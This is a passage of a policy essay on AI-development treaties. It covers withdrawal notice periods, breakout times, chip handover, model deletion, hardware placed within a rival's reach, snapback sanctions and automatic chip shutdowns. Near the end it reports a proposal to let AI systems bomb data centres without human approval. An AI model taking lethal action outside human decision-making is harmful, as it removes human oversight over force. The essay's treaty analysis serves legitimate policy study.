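The parties to MIRI's agreement can accept a long notice period because Article XII lets them act against countries inside or outside the agreement without withdrawing. Finke, by contrast, assumes that the parties may be unable to prevent or even predict an outside country's purchase of chips, which makes withdrawal their main response.

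Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of competing, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. But that treaty allowed any party to end it on two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan eventually did. It is therefore better evidence for a long minimum term than for omitting a withdrawal clause.

### Whether an outsider could build in four months

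Finke's fastest case, at four months, was exceptionally fast. The gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from the completion of a building's roof to first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network, which is longer than Finke's fastest case took for the whole project.

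An outsider that begins with empty land would therefore probably need a year or more, in which case a notice period longer than four months would be safe. An outsider that already has a suitable building with power might come much closer to Finke's figure. Epoch AI's build times come from American sites, so they are weak evidence of how long a government elsewhere would take if it can ignore planning rules or has trouble getting transformers and chips.

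Finke's calculation also leaves out the time the parties need to notice the construction and restart their own work. Suppose they give notice one month after the outsider breaks ground. If the outsider finishes the site in month 4, the parties cannot resume work until month 5. They may still stay ahead, because the outsider has to train its model after the site opens, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. But if the parties need two months to restart, they lose most of that margin.

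Satellites could reveal the construction early. Epoch AI can usually get low-resolution images of a site about every three days, although clouds sometimes hide it and sharper images are sporadic. A cleared field could be the site of a data centre or a warehouse. Cooling equipment and power lines are better evidence, but they appear later. Finke accepts that large-scale monitoring of compute might give the parties more warning, and that future data centres might take less time to build. More warning would allow a longer notice period, and faster building would require a shorter one.

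### The warning that a departing country gives

For the remaining members, the important period is the time between a country's announcement that it is leaving and the day it has the prohibited capability. The length of that period depends on whether, before giving notice, the country complied fully, prepared within the rules, or advanced in secret.

A country that has complied fully, and continues to comply until its notice expires, gives a warning of N + B.

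A country can also prepare within the rules by constructing buildings, securing a power supply, retaining skilled staff and doing whatever research the treaty permits. Once a building was finished and powered, fitting it out would take only about five months by Epoch AI's estimate, and less if the equipment were ready.

Permitted research could save even more time. Finke's treaty caps training compute but doesn't stop researchers from improving their methods, and Finke expects them to continue. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After a year of such progress, a party with 10,000 chips that had needed 290 days for a training run would need about 97, shortening its breakout time by more than six months without buying more chips or violating the treaty. A single discovery can bring a larger gain.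 By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, about as much as two ordinary years of progress.

MIRI's draft forbids that research and would monitor where former AI researchers work. Such monitoring may be feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But the only things Article XV names for a departing country to give up are chips and chip-making equipment. It doesn't mention buildings or power supplies, and the country would also keep its researchers.

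A country that has made progress in secret can continue its work after it gives notice. The other countries then have only as much warning as the remaining work takes, however long the notice period is.

The table assumes that all three countries keep their chips, that lawful preparation has halved the second country's breakout time, and that the third has secretly done half the work and continues at the same speed.

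| Departing country | Notice period | Warning if B is 2 months | Warning if B is 6 months | Warning if B is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied fully | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Complied fully | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| Complied fully | 12 months | 14 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Prepared lawfully | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
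| Prepared lawfully | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| Prepared lawfully | 12 months | 13 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| Advanced in secret | 3, 4 or 12 months | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |

If the other countries need 4 months to stop the departing country, they have enough time in every case where it complied fully. If it prepared lawfully, they have no time to spare when N is 3 and B is 2, but enough in the other cases. If it worked in secret, they can stop it only if the full breakout time is 18 months.

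Governments often take longer than 4 months to respond. The Security Council took more than ten months to impose its first sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's board referred the case. With a response that slow, 3 or 4 months' notice protects the other parties only when the breakout time, B, is 18 months, even if the departing country has complied fully. A 12-month notice period protects them in all six cases of full compliance or lawful preparation, because the notice period alone is longer than the response time.

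A long notice period also gives the departing country time to prepare. If B is 18 months and half of the work is lawful, the country can do all nine months of lawful work after announcing its withdrawal and still finish it before a 12-month notice expires. The other parties then get 21 months of warning, instead of the 30 they would get if the country stayed idle during the notice period.

The same problem arises when a treaty has a fixed end date. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A fixed end date works like a notice that every party gives on the day it signs. Finke points out that developers confident of the end date could prepare before it, and that the parties might have to widen the restrictions to prevent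 this. Otherwise the parties could all reach the last day with much shorter breakout times than they had at the start.

If a country that has secretly violated the treaty stops work during the notice period, it gives the other parties as much warning as a country that has prepared lawfully, but they need inspectors to tell whether it has stopped. A country that expects to finish the work undetected has no reason to announce its withdrawal, so it may give no warning.

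### What the handover of chips adds

The chip handover in MIRI's Article XV would protect the other parties far more than the notice period would. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories and equipment that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A single departing country would probably need less time, because it could try to buy or smuggle chips that other countries still made. Even if it needed only two years, the others would have 36 months of warning under a 12-month notice period, compared with 14 if it had kept its chips and had a breakout time of 2 months.

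Article XV sets no dates for the handover within the 12 months. A country could keep most of its chips until the last few weeks, which would leave time for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ceiling. With 100,000 chips, such a run takes 290 days. Inspectors stationed in the data centre should notice it, but governments would have to stop it before it finished.

A government that wants superintelligence also has little reason to use a withdrawal clause under which it would lose its chips. It would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to repudiate it openly. Finke warns more generally that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Scher and colleagues answer that an agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's exit could lead others to follow, although they concede that sanctions did not stop North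 Korea. Their clause closes the lawful route to superintelligence, but it encourages a determined government to cheat or repudiate the agreement, and a notice period gives no protection against either. The agreement therefore depends even more on finding and stopping violations.

### How much AI could improve during the notice period

A country that keeps its obligations makes no prohibited progress during the notice period. A country outside the treaty can advance at full speed in those months, and so can a departing country that ignores the limits. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, roughly indicates how much they could gain. Kinniment and colleagues found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, so over N months it grows by a factor of about 2^(N ÷ 3.6).

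| Notice period | Growth in time horizon | Growth if the pace doubled | Reduction in compute needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times | 3 times |

Starting from 20-hour tasks, models would be able to do tasks of about 36 hours after three months, 43 after four and 200 after twelve, or five weeks of full-time work for a skilled person. The table includes the third column because progress has recently sped up. Mowshowitz reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing no clear bottleneck that would prevent another speedup. The last column shows the much slower improvement in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. Training efficiency translates more directly into breakout time.

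Tenfold growth in the time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks become steadily harder. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this complicates comparisons with the past more than it weakens a forecast for the next few months.

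The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would put growth over 12 months between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would cancel out when comparing the start and end of a notice period. But the doubling time could also change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

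METR measures the time-horizon trend mostly on tasks with checkable answers, but a breakout also requires judgment about what research to do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an outsider still needs humans to choose its research directions, a tenfold longer horizon may shorten its breakout time by much less than a factor of ten.

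Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's work with those that OpenAI and Google report for real internal work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If his comparison is sound, an estimate of tenfold growth in a year is too high for the work that matters most in a breakout.

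Even the lower estimates give reason to worry about a 12-month notice period. Based on the efficiency trend alone, an outsider free to do research would need only a third as many chips at the end of the period as at the start. Over 3 or 4 months, its gain would be small enough for the parties to overcome with a moderate lead.

### When notice delays the response

A notice period can also delay a country that wants to respond to a violation. Suppose two countries have agreed to pause, and the follower cheats. If the leader may restart its own programme only by withdrawing from the treaty, it has to wait out the N-month notice period after it finds the violation.

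In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain a pause only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.89 months plus the leader's delay in restarting. If a notice period of N months is the only delay, the catch-up time must be at least N + 6.89 months. The actual catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause and falls as compute grows.

| Notice before the leader may restart | Catch-up time needed | Last month the pause can be sustained | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
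|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 3 months | 9.89 months | About 7 | About 21 |
| 4 months | 10.89 months | About 4 | About 17 |
| 12 months | 18.89 months | Never sustainable | Never sustainable |

Gan gives dates only for delays of up to two months. The figures for 3, 4 and 12 months are new, calculated by linear interpolation between his catch-up times. For delays of one and two months, the same method gives dates within a tenth of a month of his. All these dates depend on Gan's illustrative values for what governments gain and lose.

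The pause could start only if the notice period were no longer than 12 minus 6.89, or about 5 months, so the six months in the ABM and INF treaties would be too long. Any further delay would shorten the pause. If the leader needed another month to restart after its notice expired, the pause would last until about month 4 with 3 months' notice, and less than a month with 4 months' notice.

The longest notice period in the table therefore protects the parties best against a country that withdraws honestly, but it also leaves them most exposed to one that cheats. A follower can cheat knowing that the leader must wait a year to withdraw, which is ample time to catch up even if inspectors discover the follower's work on the first day.

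The parties can avoid this delay by letting the victim of a violation suspend its own obligations at once. The general law of treaties allows suspension after a material breach, but it normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Unless the treaty states that suspension takes effect immediately, the leader could face the same three-month delay or a dispute over what counts as urgent.

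MIRI's draft avoids the delay by letting parties act against a violator without leaving the agreement or waiting for a notice period to expire. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection of a suspected site, the country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council decides quickly, the whole procedure could take little more than a week, after which the other parties could take protective action. This action is meant to stop the violator, whereas Gan's leader tries to stay ahead by resuming its own development. Protective action avoids a renewed race, but it may require an attack on another country's data centres.

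A right to suspend depends on others accepting that a breach occurred. If the evidence is doubtful, a leader that restarts at once may look like the violator, and a cautious one may give formal notice and wait. In Finke's scenario there is no breach, because the outsider never promised to limit itself. Finke thinks the outsider's advance might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which under general international law can justify leaving a treaty. But the conditions for that are strict, and the parties would probably disagree about whether they were met. For a treaty without MIRI's power to act against outsiders, the notice period N is therefore part of the response time.

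Notice can also delay members that only want to keep pace with a country that is leaving lawfully. If all members have the same notice period, one that gives notice a month after the first country must stay a month after that country can leave. Each member would therefore be tempted to give notice on the same day as the first, as a precaution. A longer period would not reduce that temptation, but it would give governments more time to persuade one another to withdraw their notices, as the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its notice in 1993. Under MIRI's draft, a member that followed a rival out would have to give up its chips, so it would do better to stay and insist that the rival hand over its own.

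### A threshold actor that refuses inspection

Suppose a country with 100,000 chips and a breakout time of 2 months gives notice and shuts out inspectors on the same day. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, it could use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP during a 3-month notice period, 4 × 10^26 during 4 months and 1.3 × 10^27 during 12 months. Even the 3-month total is about 300 times MIRI's ceiling.

The other parties can't check whether the withdrawing country is using its chips in this way, so they can count on no more than 2 months of warning, and less if it had already begun in secret. Extending the notice period from 3 months to 12 doesn't increase the warning they can rely on. If they treat the expiry date as the start of the danger, the extension also gives the country four times as much unobserved compute before they act.

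When a departing country refuses inspection, the notice period helps only if the refusal is itself a violation that the other parties can respond to immediately. Article XV requires a departing country to cooperate with inspectors throughout the 12 months, so the other parties could object before the period ended. However, the draft doesn't make clear whether refusal alone would justify protective action. Article XII requires credible evidence that a country is developing superintelligence or is about to, and a refusal is at most indirect evidence of that.

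The inspection rules are weakest for the United States and China. A party can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Both countries sit on the Council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still gather its own intelligence and receive all the technical body's data. Either could also take protective action alone, because the Council reviews such action only afterwards. But that country would have to decide, on intelligence that others might dispute, whether to act against a nuclear power.

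The announcement would still be a useful warning. The other countries would learn on the first day that the country intends to leave, and its refusal of inspection would give them a strong reason to suspect the worst. If they need 4 months to respond, they will be 2 months too late. If they have already agreed on a response and can carry it out in 1 month, they will have a month to spare, provided the country had not already begun. Both results are the same whether the notice period is 3 months or 12.

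Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with existing chips might break out too quickly for others to stop it. Their proposed agreement would let countries keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it would rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce it. If a country expels the inspectors, most of the verification ends. The other countries then have to decide within weeks whether to use force, and no notice period can give them more time.

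## Treaty terms that lengthen breakout or make exit slower

A longer notice period doesn't help against a country that is two months from a decisive capability and expels the inspectors. A treaty might still help if it keeps every member further from that capability, places chips where rivals can disable them, or specifies in advance how members will respond.

### Setting the limit by the time it leaves

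The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal chose a breakout time of one year and then worked out which limits would produce it. A proposal published in September 2026 applies the same method to AI. It would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous capability. Under the proposal, the dangerous capabilities are AI improving itself without human help and AI helping people carry out a biological attack.

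The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least one year and sets a longer target to allow for error. If estimates are three times too long, an estimate of three years leaves one year, an estimate of two years leaves eight months, and an estimate of one year leaves only four months. Only the upper end of the proposed range therefore protects the full year. By comparison, the Security Council took more than ten months to impose its first sanctions on Iran. An error that large is quite possible, since METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, already differs by a factor of 2.3, and nobody knows how much work remains.

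This method sets a lower limit than simply stopping short of danger would. In the earlier example of four steps that each double the speed of research, freezing everyone after the second step leaves a breakout time of just over two months, while freezing them after the first leaves just over five.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit FLOP because, they point out, nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A limit based on breakout time requires an even harder prediction, because someone also has to estimate how long the remaining work would take. The September proposal deals with this by continuing to revise the limits and trading one against another, as the negotiators did with Iran. It suggests, only as an illustration, that allowing a stronger model and a given number of chips might leave about as much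 breakout time as allowing a weaker model and twice as many.

The authority would have to be able to lower the limit on permitted models as well as raise it. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority might withdraw the strongest permitted model and return to the one before it. The model's owner and its government would object, and under MIRI's draft the government might prevail. The head of the technical body can tighten the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval. The treaty could instead keep the tighter limit in force until both countries agreed to relax it. Each would then have to accept that the other could hold it to a limit that later proved unnecessary.

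### Deleting existing models

According to the September proposal, AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement, so freezing it at its current level would not leave enough time. The proposal therefore favoured deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Published models limit how much time deletion can add, because a violator could start from the best of them. The proposal put open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Chan and colleagues cited an estimate of four months. At the same pace of research, deletion would add at most four to eight months, raising the breakout time from 12–24 months to 16–32. To get from 16 months to 36, a treaty would also have to slow research by a factor of 2.25. By Ord's equation, that means cutting compute by a little over half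 if research speed is proportional to compute, or by about 80 percent if it is proportional to the square root of compute.

Without a limit on chips, deleting models might add very little to breakout time. In 29 days, a developer that kept its data, its methods and 100,000 chips could replace a deleted model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors can watch an owner erase every known copy of a model, but they can't prove that nobody kept another. They can more easily check that nobody is running the model on a large scale. MIRI's draft provides for cameras in data centres, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to confirm that the owner described it truthfully. A hidden copy could still run on a small scale. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with more than a trillion parameters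 at one byte each. That cluster couldn't run the large numbers of copies that speed up a laboratory's research, but it might be enough for someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Deletion therefore protects better against faster AI research than against the misuse of a model to build weapons.

Americans could object that all the models named for deletion are American, while Chinese models already public would survive. One reply is that Chinese developers also depend on American progress. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and less advanced methods to steal. Deletion would have a similar effect, but the United States would still lose much of its present lead.

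### Fewer chips

MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap the world's annual production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacing old chips and expanding modestly. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks mainly because compute keeps growing during the pause, and the cap would limit that growth. The draft also treats chip factories more strictly than chips. Even members would need the Council's unanimous approval to import chip-making equipment, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

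A cap on chip production can't by itself keep breakout time constant if training methods improve. Suppose a fifth of all AI chips wear out each year and factories stop making new ones. After a year, 80 percent of the chips remain. If better methods let each chip do three times as much useful training, in line with the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, effective capacity would be 2.4 times its original level. To keep breakout time constant, the treaty would therefore also have to restrict research or reduce the stock of chips much faster.

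Chipmakers and their customers would bear most of the cost. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own leverage and would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees. Scher and colleagues reply that monitored chips could keep running existing AI services, and that members would have access to chips that outsiders could not buy. Removing the chips and their supply chain altogether would lengthen breakout much more, but it would also end those services.

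A contributor to the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes restricting chips heavily while letting methods improve, which they think could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. One of the plan's authors considers this competitive with their own plan, which takes the opposite approach and involves building far more chips.

### Plan A: hardware within a rival's reach

That plan is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of its contributors, describes its main steps. The United States and China take joint control of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AI of that level to work on safety.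 In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The plan allows compute to grow on the view that chips are easier to guard than ideas. Extra compute would also let developers use safer methods that need more processing. But if the deal collapsed, everyone would resume the race with far more chips than before. Forethought calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast.

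| Year of collapse | Compute, compared with 2030 | Length of an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, the one-year breakout time would shrink less, to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Either result would leave too little time for sanctions or diplomacy.

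Plan A therefore makes the response faster. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, but each could destroy its own as it left to keep the other from taking them. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the foreign sites are meant to let the parties destroy data centres without bloodshed instead of starting a world war. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

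MIRI's draft exposes hardware less. It lets large data centres stay in place under private ownership, but suggests that inspectors be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours. Concentrating chips in known places would also make them easier to disable.

Forethought doubts that even Plan A's response would be fast enough. A violator could copy its model and its new methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It could also disable the shutdown mechanism in secret, or fly in troops to defend the site. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its data centres. This becomes harder with a third power. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to rely on China to disable them.

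The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Because Plan A expects AI and robots to do most of the world's work by then, Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax export controls, and lobbying against such destruction would be far stronger.

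The size of the reserves creates another problem. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but the US reserve would be ten times the size of China's. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying both countries' exposed hardware, China would end up much further behind in compute. The United States might also be tempted to end the deal just to restore its old lead. Reserves closer to the 2040 ratio would reduce both risks, but the United States would have to give up much of its insurance.

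### Whether Plan A is a deal at all

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has detailed rules for destroying computers but almost none for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree. The essay compares this to having a Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals. Governments would want to know how they would settle such disputes before putting their economies at each other's mercy.

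One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had deliberately left this open, that even the loose version would be better than the current race, and that the team would welcome a better procedure. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials distrusted one another but were in constant contact. Such contact would help with everyday disputes, but it is less reassuring when one side thinks the other is days from superintelligence. The wartime allies also didn't hold switches that could shut down each other's industry.

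Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states with their own interests. Either could demand concessions, change its mind after an election or refuse to become a target. The plan could offer them a share of the computing power, but they would then become additional parties whose withdrawal could break the deal.

### Snapback, the Iran deal's automatic sanctions

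Governments tried to make the return of sanctions automatic in Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran deal in July 2015. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a significant violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under this procedure, known as snapback, no veto could block the sanctions.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but it had left the deal two years earlier, and most of the Council denied that it still had the right. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power expired. They offered a delay if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay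 also received four votes, and the sanctions returned the next day.

Snapback worked as its drafters intended at the Council, taking 30 days, compared with the ten months the Council needed in 2006. But the European governments waited about six years to use it, and they probably acted more because the expiry date was approaching than because of any new violation.

The results were poor. Russia and China called the return of sanctions invalid, which weakened enforcement. Iran did not go back to the deal's limits, and in November 2025 it ended an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections. The sanctions came too late to affect the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60 percent. The case is weak evidence of what snapback could do against an intact programme, since Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

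An AI treaty could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. MIRI modelled the challenge inspections in its draft treaty on the convention's, but the draft currently lets a single Council member block one. Even the convention's rule is of little use if governments are reluctant to request inspections, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

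Certain events could trigger a penalty without anyone requesting it. Wagman wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that it can work without trust. The clearest signs would be events that need little interpretation. MIRI's draft, for example, requires a country to update its chip register every 90 days and admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours. If missing either deadline triggered a penalty, nobody would first have to prove that the country was building superintelligence.

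### Penalties arranged in advance

The quickest automatic penalty would be switching off chips. MIRI's draft requires owners to power down hardware whenever inspectors can't verify its use, and it allows for chips that the Council can disable remotely. Under Plan A, chips would shut down without an order if they stopped receiving "continue" messages.

Such a shutdown would also give governments more time. If the chips stop when inspectors lose access, the violator can't use them while others argue about the evidence. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 chips and a breakout time of two months, a four-month response would come two months too late unless the chips shut down on the first day and stayed off. This works only for chips that have the mechanism, so it offers no protection against a secret stock.

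Chip controls that can withstand covert tampering by a capable state aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, and think fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years. A government that openly broke the treaty could try harder to defeat the controls.

By Iklé's reasoning, automatic penalties would also deter violations better, because a penalty that is certain to follow detection can be much smaller and still deter. But false alarms would trigger penalties too. In the earlier monitoring example, only about a third of alarms were real, so a rule that destroyed data centres after one alarm would be wrong about two times in three. A temporary shutdown would be a better first step, because the parties could reverse it if the accused country proved its innocence.

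Forethought raises the more extreme possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the doubt about whether leaders would act. But according to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the principle in November 2026 that people should take part in military decisions that use AI, and strikes without human approval would conflict with it.

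Trade penalties are slower and depend on governments keeping to them. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to China in return for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales if they gave the Treasury 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved a more capable chip for a 25 percent share, and in January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A government that earns money from exports has a reason not to stop them. Writing the penalty into law beforehand would help, because officials would need a new decision to lift it. But a legislature could still repeal the law, and even a firm ban would stop only new deliveries.

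### Whether states would accept a hard exit

The terms that do most to prevent a breakout may also discourage countries from joining. Let M be what a country gains from membership compared with staying out, X what it would lose if it left or the treaty collapsed, and q the probability of either. It has reason to join only if

M > q × X

One of Plan A's authors cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If every such failure led to the loss of the exposed hardware, membership would have to be worth more than half the value of that hardware. Making exit harder also reduces q, because members think more carefully before leaving, but it can't remove the risk that a rival ends the deal. The NPT's drafters faced the same trade-off, and the right to withdraw helped bring in states that could have built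 a bomb.

A treaty can also raise M by penalizing countries that stay out. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to non-members and could stop them from renting chips abroad. This could work on most countries, but there is no larger coalition to pressure the United States or China, so each would have to pressure the other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

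China might not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other areas, including batteries, robots and electricity generation. The side that is behind usually has more reason to want a slowdown, but only if it believes that falling behind in AI would be disastrous. The features that might attract China to Plan A, such as public research and a larger share of compute, are also among Forethought's reasons for worrying about the plan. If the deal broke down after China had gained these benefits, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race.

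Hostages also create an incentive to strike first. A government that planned to break out could disable its rival's data centres just before the rival discovered the plan. "Continue" messages reduce this incentive, because the attacker's own chips would stop if the victim no longer sent them. However, they could cause accidental shutdowns, and they fail if the attacker has already disabled the mechanism. It would also be difficult to determine when to use the switch. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether a rival was near superintelligence. Each government might therefore suspect that the other would use the switch for some unrelated advantage.

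Writers who favour deterrence by sabotage answer that this vulnerability exists anyway. An AI Frontiers essay reports the objection of Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and replies that it is the bid for total dominance that is coercive. A treaty would improve on both positions in one respect, because each side would have consented to being vulnerable and would know the conditions under which the other could act. MIRI's draft even asks members not to treat measured protective action as provocation, although a country whose data centres had been attacked might not honour that promise.

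Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The parties could also make exit harder in stages, starting with inspections and temporary shutdowns and exposing more hardware to the controls only as these proved reliable. That would make the first agreement easier to sign, but members could leave most easily in the early years, when they would still have most of their chips.
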